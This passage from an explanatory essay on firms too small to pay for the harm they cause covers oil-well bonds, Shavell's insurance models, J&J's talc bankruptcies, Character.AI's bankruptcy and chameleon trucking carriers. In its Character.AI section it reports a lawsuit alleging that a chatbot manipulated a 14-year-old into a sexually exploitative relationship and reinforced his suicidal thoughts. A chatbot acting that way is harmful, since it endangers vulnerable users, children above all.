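The smallest operators reacted most to the requirement. Among operators that were already producing before 1997, 28% of the smallest fifth left in the year it took effect, compared with about 17% the year before. In the largest fifth, about 7% left in each year. Small operators also transferred far more of their leases than usual, and most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records.

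Boomhower checked whether something other than the bond might explain the results. Louisiana's oil industry faced the same oil prices but showed no similar jump, and a comparison with it still gave a 51% fall in blowouts. He also identified 1,175 operators that shared owners with at least one other operator. Treating related companies as one firm barely changed the results, so they cannot be explained by owners closing one company and continuing through another.

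Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing that firms had been relying on bankruptcy. Once operators had to put money up in advance, many of the smallest left, and the departing operators abandoned fewer wells. An operator might have left because it had planned to abandon its wells, or because it meant to plug them but could not afford the bond. Operators in the smallest fifth earned less than $27,000 a year, in 2010 dollars. The fall in orphan wells and violations favors the first explanation but does not rule out the second. An owner who had never thought about plugging costs would also look the same in these records as one who had planned not to pay them. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to operators, so the blowout figures cover the whole state and do not show that small operators caused the improvement.

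Part of the improvement came from sureties choosing whom to back. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of coverage depended on a driller's finances and safety record, and that drillers with the worst records left the market.

### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

The simplest way to keep out firms that cannot pay is to require minimum assets. This rule does not make the firms that qualify more careful, and it excludes some firms that ought to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but is so unlikely to have an accident that its expected harm is about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would shut out an owner who could easily pay that $100,000. In Shavell's 2005 model, the best minimum is therefore always lower than the possible harm.

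Compulsory insurance lets such an owner enter the business, because she needs only enough money for the premium. It also makes firms more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take. Suppose the firm with $1 million must buy $10 million of coverage to do the risky job described above. A fair premium is $500,000 without the precaution and $100,000 with it. The precaution now saves the firm $400,000, the same amount it saves society, so the firm takes it. Shavell proved that, under these conditions, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement.

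The result can reverse if insurers cannot observe care. A firm with $6 million and no insurance would spend $200,000 on the precaution, because it reduces the firm's expected losses by $240,000. If the law makes that firm buy $10 million of coverage at a premium that doesn't depend on its care, an accident no longer costs it anything, and it has no financial reason to take the precaution. The insurer expects this and charges $500,000. Victims get paid, but an accident is five times as likely as it would be with the precaution.

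Partial coverage can also make a firm less careful, because the premium uses up money that the firm would otherwise risk losing. Shavell's example is a person with $200,000 who faces a possible $1 million liability and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of coverage. An accident would bankrupt her with or without the coverage, but after paying the premium she has only $170,000 to lose, so she has less reason to be careful.

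Two of Shavell's numerical examples show when compulsory insurance does better than an asset minimum and when it does worse. In the first, an accident causes $100 of harm and has a 10% chance of happening however careful people are. Some people would gain $5 from the activity and others $15, so only the second group should take part. An asset minimum has to be $50 to discourage the first group, but it then also excludes anyone in the second group who has less than that. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 costs $10, so people who would gain $5 stay out, and anyone who would gain $15 can take part with as little as $10 in assets.

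In the second example, people can reduce the risk by taking care, but insurers cannot see whether they do. An accident again does $100 of harm, and a precaution costing $2.49 cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. Half the people have $20 and half have $50, and they would gain either $5 or $13 from the activity. The precaution saves someone with $50 an expected $2.50, one cent more than it costs, so he takes it. It would save someone with $20 only $1, so he skips it and creates $15 of expected harm, more than he could gain. Requiring at least $50 in assets keeps out everyone with $20, and the others still take the precaution. An insurance requirement has to exceed about $87 to keep the poorer people out. At that level the richer people have to buy insurance too, and after paying the premium they have too little left to lose for the precaution to be worth its cost.

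So the choice depends largely on what insurers can check. They can verify that a plant has installed a safety device, but judging how well it trains its staff is harder. Insurers of AI agents would have similar trouble judging how closely a firm supervises its agents.

Shavell's comparison concerns precautions that make accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that when care reduces the size of the harm instead, the best policy can be to ban anyone who could not pay for the harm in full. Shavell also thought that asset and insurance requirements both tend to do more harm than good when the victims are a firm's own customers, since customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product, but this argument is weak where customers cannot see the danger.

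### Bonds and the cost of plugging wells

A company can show a regulator $250,000 in its bank account and pay the money to its owner the following week. A cash bond prevents this, because the operator cannot get the money back until it plugs its wells. If a surety guarantees the bond and has to pay, it can normally demand repayment from the operator, so the operator still loses by defaulting as long as it has anything left. Ordinary liability insurance gives the operator much less reason to worry about a payout. But a cash bond ties up money, and a surety charges for assessing each operator, so some operators may have to give up wells that are worth running.

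A bond's effectiveness depends on its size, and most bonds for wells are small. Texas operators with 100 or more wells have to post $250,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, while a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000 to plug and clean up. The bond covers 6% to 13% of the total cost for an operator with 100 wells, and about 1% for one with 1,000.

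Other states have similar gaps. *Managing Environmental Liability*, an evaluation from the research organization Resources for the Future, found that required bonds were less than the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds paid for one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015 and would cover 18% of the cost of plugging New Mexico's orphan wells. New Mexico now has more than 3,000 orphan wells. The state reported collecting nothing from bonds in three recent fiscal years, according to the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025).

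The Texas requirement could still change small operators' behavior in 2002, probably for two reasons. Even a modest fee mattered to a business earning a few thousand dollars a month, and an operator had to stop if no surety would back it and it had no cash to deposit. But a large operator with hundreds of worn-out wells can choose between spending millions to plug them and giving up $250,000.

TIPRO (2023), a Texas producers' association, replies that bonds were meant to cover only part of the cleanup cost. They are one of more than 20 sources of money for the state's cleanup fund, and most of the fund comes from fees and taxes on the industry. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the public pays for everything. But a shared fund gives individual operators no reason to plug their own wells, and it makes those that plug them pay for other operators' unplugged wells.

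*Bonding Requirements for Oil and Gas Wells in Pennsylvania* (Weber, 2021) recommended that the state review its bond amounts every two years as costs change and stop using blanket bonds, which cover many wells for one sum. Even with larger bonds, operators could still delay plugging their wells. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) describes landowners who believe that companies keep wells barely producing to avoid the cost of plugging them. The Texas regulator responded that all the wells on one disputed lease were producing.

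### Regulators, parents and buyers

A regulator could instead order the firm to take the $200,000 precaution, whatever its assets. This works only if the regulator knows which precautions are worth taking, and the firm still does not pay the full cost of the risk that remains. Under strict liability, the firm with $1 million would spend $200,000 on the precaution and face another $10,000 in expected damages, so it would accept a job worth $250,000 even though the full cost to society is $300,000. Regulation can also leave gaps. Federal rules on waste disposal applied to working plants throughout the years that Akey and Appel studied, yet ground pollution still rose where parent companies gained protection from liability. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, but imprisoning them is expensive.

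Another option is to make a richer party pay. If a parent with $20 million is liable for its subsidiary's accidents, the precaution saves the group the full $400,000, and a parent that can see what the subsidiary is doing will insist on it. Making a bank liable for its borrower's accidents, however, can make the borrower less careful, because the bank will charge more interest and leave the borrower with less to lose. In some of the models that Shavell reviews, it is therefore best to make such third parties liable for only part of the harm.

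A company can also avoid responsibility for an old well by selling it to an unrelated company. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) covers hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. The wells were in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026). Wells that earned little were especially likely to go to firms that earned little. After a transfer, wells produced about as much as comparable wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them.

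Some of these sales may make economic sense, because a small firm may run an old well more cheaply than a large one. Similar output doesn't rule this out, since a buyer could produce the same amount of oil for less. But the buyers' lack of money would explain why they plug fewer wells, and lower operating costs would not. The records do not show what the sellers intended.

ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, a company that came to the oil fields of Texas and New Mexico in 2015 and acquired several hundred wells that larger companies had drilled decades earlier. Within four years it had filed for bankruptcy, and its leaders had moved assets and liabilities among companies they managed. Making parent companies liable would not apply to a company that had sold its wells to Remnant. To cover such sales, the law would have to keep former owners responsible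 for plugging the wells, or require the buyer to post a full bond before the sale.

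## Johnson & Johnson's talc claims and Character.AI's bankruptcy

The taxi corporations that Walkovszky sued owned little before his accident. A rich company that already faces lawsuits, however, has assets that claimants can reach when they sue. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried three times to settle tens of thousands of claims over its baby powder through the bankruptcy of a new subsidiary, while keeping its own business out of bankruptcy. The courts rejected all three attempts. By contrast, Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families sued over suicides and other harm to their children, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 because it was spending far more than it earned.

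### The Texas two-step

Claimants say J&J's talc products contained asbestos and gave them cancer, which the company denies. By early 2023 it faced more than 40,000 lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Bankruptcy Ruling Knocks Money Deal in ‘Texas Two-Step’* (2023).

Texas law lets a company split into two or more companies and decide which of them takes each asset and each debt, which is called a "divisional merger". A business can use this to put all the injury claims against it into one new company and have only that company file for bankruptcy. Lawyers call this the Texas two-step, and Bracewell's *Texas "Two-Step" Forward, Three Steps Back for Mass Tort Debtors* traces several large bankruptcies to it.

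In October 2021, J&J used a divisional merger to split the subsidiary that had sold its talc powder into two companies. One kept the consumer business. The other, LTL Management, took the talc liabilities and some funding arrangements but no operating business, as Mayer Brown's *Opinion Alert* (2023) describes. LTL filed for bankruptcy within days.

Under the main funding agreement, J&J and the new consumer company promised to cover LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5 billion. LTL could therefore draw on roughly as much money as claimants could have reached in the old subsidiary, which gave J&J an answer to anyone who accused it of leaving claimants with an empty company.

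A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops lawsuits against the company that files. The stay did not cover J&J, which had not filed, so LTL asked the bankruptcy judge to shield J&J and its other affiliates too, and the judge agreed. J&J then had a bankrupt company's protection from lawsuits but could keep running its business and paying dividends without a bankruptcy court's supervision.

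### Why the courts rejected three filings

In January 2023 three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Delaware, unanimously ordered that LTL's case be dismissed. A company has to file for bankruptcy in good faith, and the judges held that this requires financial distress. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Music Stops on the Texas Two-Step* (2023), they found none because LTL could draw on the funding agreement without ever repaying the money, and its predecessor had often succeeded in defending or settling talc claims. The judges called LTL "highly solvent" and, in a passage that Reorg (2023) quotes, compared the funding agreement to "an ATM disguised as a contract".

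The bankruptcy court formally dismissed the case in April. Within hours, LTL replaced the agreement with a smaller one. According to the Third Circuit (2024), only LTL's direct parent backed the new promise, which was worth about $30 billion. LTL's chief legal officer admitted that the company had accepted less money in order to resolve the concerns that had led to the dismissal. LTL then filed for bankruptcy again. The bankruptcy judge found that LTL was still not in financial distress, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision in 2024.

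For its third attempt, J&J created another subsidiary, Red River Talc, which filed for bankruptcy in Houston in September 2024. According to ElevenFlo's *Red River Talc Bankruptcy*, the US Trustee, a Justice Department office that monitors bankruptcies, called the filing a "textbook example of bad faith". Before filing, Red River had asked claimants to vote on a settlement. It needed support from 75% of them because its plan relied on a special rule for asbestos bankruptcies that can bind people who vote no and people who have not yet fallen ill.

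Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan on March 31, 2025. Claimants had cast over 90,000 votes, but he found that at least half could not be counted, the American Bankruptcy Institute reports. According to Fidelity's *US judge rejects J&J's $10 billion baby powder settlement*, J&J had rushed the vote, and some lawyers testified that they had been forced to vote on their clients' behalf.

The plan would also have ended claims against J&J and others that had not filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024, in opioid maker Purdue Pharma's case, that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot do this without the claimants' consent. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) explains that Red River argued for an exception because its plan would pay claims in full, but Lopez disagreed.

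| Bankruptcy filing | Money offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LTL, October 2021 | $2 billion at first | Appeals court ordered dismissal, January 2023 |
| LTL, April 2023 | $8.9 billion over 25 years | Judge dismissed it, July 2023 |
| Red River, September 2024 | About $10 billion over 25 years | Judge dismissed it, March 2025 |

Drugwatch's *Judge Shoots Down J&J's Multibillion-Dollar Talc Settlement Plan* (2025) gives the $10 billion figure. The Texas Lawbook gives $9 billion and 90,000 cases, while the news story carried by Fidelity gives over 60,000 claimants. Depending on which figures are right, the average claimant would have received between $100,000 and $167,000 before lawyers' fees, paid over many years.

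J&J did not appeal. It said it would fight the claims in the ordinary courts and reverse about $7 billion it had set aside for them, according to MT Newswires' *Johnson & Johnson Faces Setback as Bankruptcy Court Denies Talc Settlement Plan* (2025). Three groups of women asked Lopez to reconsider, and he refused. In October 2025 a Los Angeles jury awarded $966 million to the family of a woman who died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. Most of the award was punitive damages, which judges often reduce.

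A two-step may work better in the Fourth Circuit. LTL first filed in North Carolina, which is in that circuit, but a judge there moved the case to New Jersey. Courts in the Fourth Circuit dismiss a bankruptcy for bad faith only if the challenger shows both that the company filed in bad faith and that it has no hope of reorganizing. A company whose rich parent has promised to fund it can usually reorganize, so the funding that led the Third Circuit to reject LTL's bankruptcy would have helped LTL in the Fourth. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building-products company, used a Texas split to move its asbestos claims into a company called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit upheld an order that protected Georgia-Pacific itself from asbestos suits.

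### Fraudulent transfers

Fraudulent transfer law, called voidable transactions law in many newer state statutes, sometimes lets creditors recover property that a debtor has given away. A creditor can use it in two ways.

She can prove that the debtor moved the property with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Debtors rarely admit to this, so courts look for signs of it, such as the debtor giving the property to a relative or an affiliated company, keeping control of it, hiding the transfer, or making the transfer soon after someone threatened to sue.

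She can also win without proving bad intent, by showing that the debtor got much less than the property was worth and could not pay its debts afterwards. If she wins, the court can cancel the transfer or make the recipient pay. In most states she has about four years from the transfer to sue, and federal bankruptcy law covers transfers made in the two years before the filing.

Suppose a company with $1 million injures a woman and owes her $800,000. The next day it gives its parent $950,000 and gets nothing in return. She counts as a creditor from the moment of the injury, even before a court rules on her claim. The company has only $50,000 left, so she can ask a court to make the parent return the other $750,000 she is owed.

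Now suppose the parent gave the company $1,000 at the start and kept the rest of its money. The company never owned the rest, so it made no transfer that a court could undo. The woman would need another way to collect from the parent, such as piercing the corporate veil.

A company that pays out its income before it injures anyone falls between these examples. In the opening example, the $1,000 company paid its $20,000 fee to its parent before the stranger had a claim. She was not yet a creditor, so it would not help her to show that the payment left the company unable to cover its existing debts. She would have to prove that the company meant to avoid paying future creditors, or that it kept unreasonably little for the business it was doing. The second argument seems promising when a company takes on a job that could do $1 million of harm, but she would have to convince a judge of how much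 it should have kept.

J&J divided its subsidiary after the talc claims had arisen, so claimants could have challenged the split as a fraudulent transfer if it had left LTL without money. The Texas statute would have been an obstacle because, under it, assets pass to the new companies without any "transfer." But the same code preserves creditors' existing rights, and a judge might not accept that a state can avoid fraudulent transfer law by not calling the division a transfer.

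The funding agreement largely removed this danger for J&J, but it also made LTL too rich to file for bankruptcy in the Third Circuit. If J&J had promised much less, LTL would have been in distress, but claimants would have had a much better case that J&J had stripped it of assets. In a footnote to *In re LTL Management LLC* (2023), the Third Circuit observed that if LTL gave up its funding agreement to qualify for bankruptcy, creditors might ask whether it had received fair value in exchange. LTL gave up about half of the money a few months later. Since even the smaller agreement left LTL solvent, the courts dismissed its second case without deciding whether the exchange was a fraudulent transfer.

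### Whether bankruptcy treats claimants better

Defenders of these bankruptcies argue that a single court can get claimants paid faster and more evenly than thousands of separate trials can. The court can estimate all the claims together and set up a trust that pays similar amounts to people with similar illnesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce led a brief in LTL's first appeal, arguing that history and precedent support using bankruptcy for mass injury claims that threaten to make a company insolvent.

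The results of talc trials vary widely. A Missouri jury awarded $4.69 billion to 22 women in 2018, and an appeals court later cut the total by more than half. Other juries have awarded nothing. Two women with the same illness and similar histories could receive very different amounts because they sued in different places.

A trust can also reserve money for people who become ill later. Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) reports that Randi Ellis, the court-appointed representative for future claimants, argued that dismissing Red River's case would make it harder for them to recover anything. Her concern is serious, because a woman who does not yet know she is ill cannot sue or negotiate.

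Opponents replied that a wealthy company should not use bankruptcy to deny cancer victims their day in court. This answers part of the defenders' case well. When a company has $10 million and owes $100 million, the first claimants to win could take everything, so making all of them wait and share is fair to the rest. But J&J had enough money to pay both early and later winners. Future claimants also need a trust less when the company that would otherwise pay them is likely to stay solvent for decades.

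Bankruptcy was also slow. J&J's three attempts took almost three and a half years and produced no approved settlement. By 2025, Bestwall had been in bankruptcy for more than seven years and still had no approved plan for paying its asbestos claimants.

The defenders' best argument is that bankruptcy pays claimants evenly. J&J could have offered equal payments outside bankruptcy, but such a settlement binds only the people who accept it. Under the Red River plan, a 75% vote would have bound everyone else too. J&J would have known its total cost, and people who wanted a jury trial would have lost the chance to have one. Congress could decide that predictable, even payments are worth this loss, but it should then also prevent the company from setting the amount by rushing the vote.

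### Character.AI, its founders and Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on chatbots at Google before they founded Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to AI characters. According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion.

In 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, calls this an unusual route to an acquisition. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that Google had paid about $2.7 billion. Much of the money went to Character.AI's shareholders. Google got the people and technology it wanted without owning a company that might face lawsuits. It may have chosen this structure for other reasons, such as speed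 or avoiding a merger review, and there is no evidence that anyone set up Character.AI to escape liability.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, both its founders and Google in Florida over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Jones's summary in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), her complaint alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

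Google answered that it had not created or managed the app. It also did not own Character.AI, so Garcia could not ask the court to pierce the veil and hold it liable as a parent company. She argued instead that Google was responsible for its own conduct, because it had supplied part of the technology and knowingly helped the company. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let both claims go forward. The ruling did not make Google liable, because a judge at that stage decides only whether the plaintiff would have a case if her allegations were true. But it let Garcia keep seeking damages from a company that could easily pay.

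Three more families sued Character.AI and Google in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. In January 2026 the companies and the founders agreed to settle with Garcia. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Jones dates the final settlement and dismissal to October 2026, the month Character.AI went bankrupt.

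The settlements ended these cases before any court could decide whether Google was liable. Having Google as a defendant probably made the families' claims worth more, but the terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much Google contributed. If Character.AI still owed a family money when it filed for bankruptcy, that family may now have to wait for payment alongside the company's other creditors. The automatic stay does not protect Google, so other victims can still sue it.

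Kentucky's attorney general has also sued the company and both founders, but not Google, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Pennsylvania and its state medical board sued the company in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026). A state can often continue a case like this after a defendant files for bankruptcy, because the automatic stay has an exception for governments enforcing their laws. But the state generally cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy.

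### How Character.AI ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports.

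Operating costs alone would probably have bankrupted Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on Koebler's article about the court documents, puts the company's computing costs at $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Between January and August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even its best month would not have covered the reduced computing bill. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

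According to Koebler, the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The monthly figures support this account, though a bankrupt company has some reason to play down the harm it is accused of causing. Lawsuits and regulators may also have scared off investors who would otherwise have covered the losses for longer. The figures don't show how much this mattered.

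### What may be left for claimants

In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. Creditors are paid from the proceeds of such a sale, and the buyer generally does not take on the seller's old debts unless it agrees to. Bidders offer more when they will not inherit old lawsuits, which helps creditors as a group. But an injured user cannot sue the new owner over what happened before the sale.

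Disney made the first bid, offering $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. According to a November court filing that Jones lists, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the other assets, offering $10 million in cash and promising to take on some liabilities.

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at the December auction for over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won its license and "certain Company claims" for $20 million. The company announced both results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete the sales around December 31.

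The platform bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). With Disney's $20 million, the two sales would bring in $44.7 million. If the debts were exactly $50 million and all the sale money went to creditors, they would receive about 89 cents on the dollar.

They will almost certainly receive less. The costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, including lawyers, bankers and the bills for keeping the service running. If the company kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month until the end of December, it would lose another $21 million to $24 million after filing. Covering those losses from the proceeds would leave $21 million to $24 million, less than half of the $50 million, before any professional fees. Disney also had a prepayment agreement with the company, so Character.AI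 may already have spent part of the $20 million. Secured lenders would also be paid before injured users.

The $50 million is a minimum, and injury claims that no court has valued could add a great deal to it. If they brought the total to $150 million and $20 million remained for all creditors, each would collect about 13 cents on the dollar, so a family that proved $5 million in damages would receive about $670,000. These figures are illustrative, and any applicable liability insurance could improve the result considerably.

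A coalition of state attorneys general has asked the court to exclude some sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. Jones points to earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. The company says that accounts and data belonging to users under 18 will not go to Smirks and Pangs, but removing chats from a database does not remove what a model has learned from them. Excluding the models would protect those users' privacy but reduce the value of the sale, so some of the same families might recover less.

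### Engineered and ordinary insolvency

Dismissing LTL's bankruptcy helped claimants who wanted to sue, because J&J could pay them, but dismissing Character.AI's would probably hurt its victims. They would be free to sue, but the company was losing millions of dollars a month. Whichever creditor moved fastest could take what was left, whereas in bankruptcy creditors of the same rank have to share it.

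Fraudulent transfer law may not help Character.AI's creditors much either. The obvious payment to challenge is the money shareholders received in Google's 2024 deal. To recover it, creditors would have to show that the payment left the company insolvent or with too little capital for its business, or that the company intended to put the money beyond their reach. The company's financial condition is harder to attack because it operated for another two years, and there is no evidence of that intent. The deal also took place more than two years before the bankruptcy, so creditors would have to rely on state laws that reach further back.

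AI companies can become judgment-proof without planning to. Character.AI cut costs by adapting other developers' openly released models instead of building its own, and by moving to cheaper computing. A company that works this way may serve millions of people but own little that creditors can sell apart from its brand, software and user accounts. Compulsory insurance, or a claim against a richer company that had helped cause the harm, would help its victims more than any rule about moving assets.

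A firm could also produce this kind of insolvency on purpose by licensing its model to a subsidiary like the $1,000 company in the opening example. The subsidiary's creditors could not take the model, because the subsidiary would never own it. A $1 million judgment would put the subsidiary in financial distress, so it would meet the requirement for bankruptcy that LTL, with $61.5 billion behind it, could not.

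## Trucking companies that reopen under new names

Bankruptcy brings a failed company's creditors into one court, but the owner of a small trucking company can avoid that by closing it, registering another and carrying on with the same trucks and drivers. American regulators call the new firm a "chameleon carrier" if the owner created it to escape fines, a shutdown order or a bad safety record. Owners also re-register for innocent reasons, such as a divorce, a death or a move, as *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) points out in a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

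The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gives each interstate carrier a number and files its inspections, crashes and fines under that number, so a carrier with a new number starts with an empty record. About 66,000 new carriers applied in 2010, far too many for FMCSA to investigate each one. Four-fifths of all carriers ran six vehicles or fewer.

### The bus crash in Sherman, Texas

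Bus companies register with the same agency. In the two years before August 2008, inspectors ordered off the road about 19% of the Angel Tours buses they checked, compared with a national average of about 8%. In May 2008 FMCSA found that the company was using drivers without the required drug tests or medical certificates, and a bus that had missed its periodic inspection. Angel Tours had 45 days to submit a plan for fixing this. It missed the deadline, and on June 23 FMCSA ordered it to stop running buses between states.

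The owner of Angel Tours stayed in business through another company, Iguala BusMex. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Motorcoach Run-Off-the-Bridge and Rollover, Sherman, Texas, August 8, 2008* (2009), the two companies had the same owner, buses, drivers, premises, routes and customers. Iguala applied for federal permission on July 27 according to the report, or June 26 according to Insurance Journal (2008), in either case after Angel Tours had received its shutdown order. FMCSA would not approve Iguala until the company proved it had $5 million of insurance, which it never did.

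On August 8 an Iguala bus was taking 55 passengers from Houston to a religious festival in Missouri when a front tire failed near Sherman. The bus broke through a bridge railing, and 17 people died. The NTSB concluded that the tire failed because it had been driven at low pressure for a long time. Iguala had no insurance in force, so the victims could not count on even the legal minimum coverage available to Walkovszky.

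Iguala was operating without approval, so better screening of applications would not have stopped this bus. Iguala's owner had also arranged to run trips under the permit of a third company, Liberty Charters and Tours. After the crash, FMCSA ordered Angel Tours, Iguala and their officers and directors to stop operating. It also barred Liberty from any dealings with the owner, a restriction that would still apply if the owner registered a fourth company.

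### How GAO searched for chameleons

GAO compared everyone who applied between 2005 and 2010 with all carriers registered since 1974. It scored each pair of new and old carriers as follows:

score = (company name × officer's name) + 2 × (Social Security number) + 2 × (employer tax number) + 2 × (Dun & Bradstreet number) + phone + 0.5 × (address)

Each item is 1 if the two carriers gave the same information and 0 otherwise. A Dun & Bradstreet number is a nine-digit business identifier. The company's name and the officer's name count only if both match, because unrelated firms often share one or the other. A matching address gets little weight because more than ten million pairs of carriers shared one, while only 201 pairs shared a Social Security number.

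GAO set the threshold at a score of 1.5. It also required that, before the new carrier registered, the old one had a motive to disappear, meaning a bankruptcy, a severe crash, a fine, a shutdown order or a failing safety rating. One applicant in 2009 had the same company name, officer and phone number as a carrier that had been in a crash and received a shutdown order. The applicant scored 2, so GAO counted it as having "chameleon attributes".

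The number of such applicants rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. About two-thirds of the increase came from growth in applications overall, and these applicants' share of the total rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. GAO then checked what had happened to the new carriers by the end of 2010.

| Outcome after registering | With chameleon attributes | Other new carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crash (a death or injury) | 18% | 6% |
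| Fine from FMCSA | 6% | 2% |
| Shutdown order for safety violations | 7% | 11% |

The crash rates probably overstate how much more dangerous these carriers were per mile, because the comparison does not adjust for miles driven or fleet size. GAO included applicants that never operated, and many genuine newcomers leave the industry soon after applying. A carrier that reopens with its old trucks and customers is also likely to drive more than a newcomer still looking for work.

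GAO also did not investigate whether the carriers it flagged were really chameleons, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how many matches were innocent. It found that old carriers with a motive were more than twice as likely to match a new applicant as those without one. In 2009, 1,198 old carriers with a motive matched a new applicant. At the rate for carriers without a motive, about 470 would have matched. So perhaps 40% of the matches were coincidences or ordinary reorganizations, and the same calculation for 2010 gives about 46%. These estimates assume that carriers with and without a motive reorganize equally often for innocent reasons. That may be wrong, since bankruptcy counts as a motive and is also an ordinary reason to start again.

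Penalties were weak too. The fine for a first evasion of the regulations was $200 to $500, while applying for permission to operate cost $300. GAO acknowledges that larger fines give carriers more reason to reopen under new names. Suppose an owner can start again for $5,000 in fees, paint and lost business. If the regulator never connects the two companies, a $50,000 fine deters the owner no more than a $5,000 one. The cost of starting again limits what the owner can lose, much as a firm's assets do in Shavell's model.

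### Registration and identity checks up to 2026

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began to vet every application from bus companies that carry paying passengers, and in 2009 it added household movers. Applicants had to answer the agency's questions before they could operate, but once a company had its permit, FMCSA had to prove that the company was a chameleon, which could take months or years.

By May 2011 FMCSA had vetted 5,777 applicants and rejected 1,408, though not all for being chameleons. Another 527 movers switched their applications to freight, which FMCSA did not yet vet. Officials suspected some did so to avoid the checks. FMCSA began testing GAO's matching method in 2013 and extended vetting to freight carriers in February 2016, according to GAO.

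Chameleons remained a problem ten years later. In February 2026 a truck crash in Indiana killed four men. The transportation secretary described four companies connected with it as chameleon carriers, according to Truckers News' *DOT places 4 carriers out of service in connection with Indiana crash* (2026). FreightWaves' *4 fatality indiana truck crash exposes chameleon carrier network again* found that one of them, KG Line Group, had shared 36 vehicles with another company, AJ Partners, which had shared 139 with a third. Carriers lease and sell trucks to one another, so shared vehicles don't prove evasion. But an owner with several related companies already registered can move work to another as soon as the regulator shuts one down.

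In May 2026 FMCSA opened a new registration system, Motus, to all carriers. The old system required only an email address, a name and a physical address, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). Motus requires a government ID and a facial scan, and outside firms check that the business exists. Existing carriers must also verify their identity to claim their profiles (Dills, *FMCSA's Motus*, 2026).

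The department says that Motus will stop carriers from cycling through registration numbers. The system should make invented applicants much rarer and reveal when one person registers repeatedly. But a facial scan cannot show whether the applicant is the real owner or a relative standing in for the owner. It is also too early to judge the results. In September FMCSA was still stabilizing the system and had paused enforcement of the updates that carriers must file every two years, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026).

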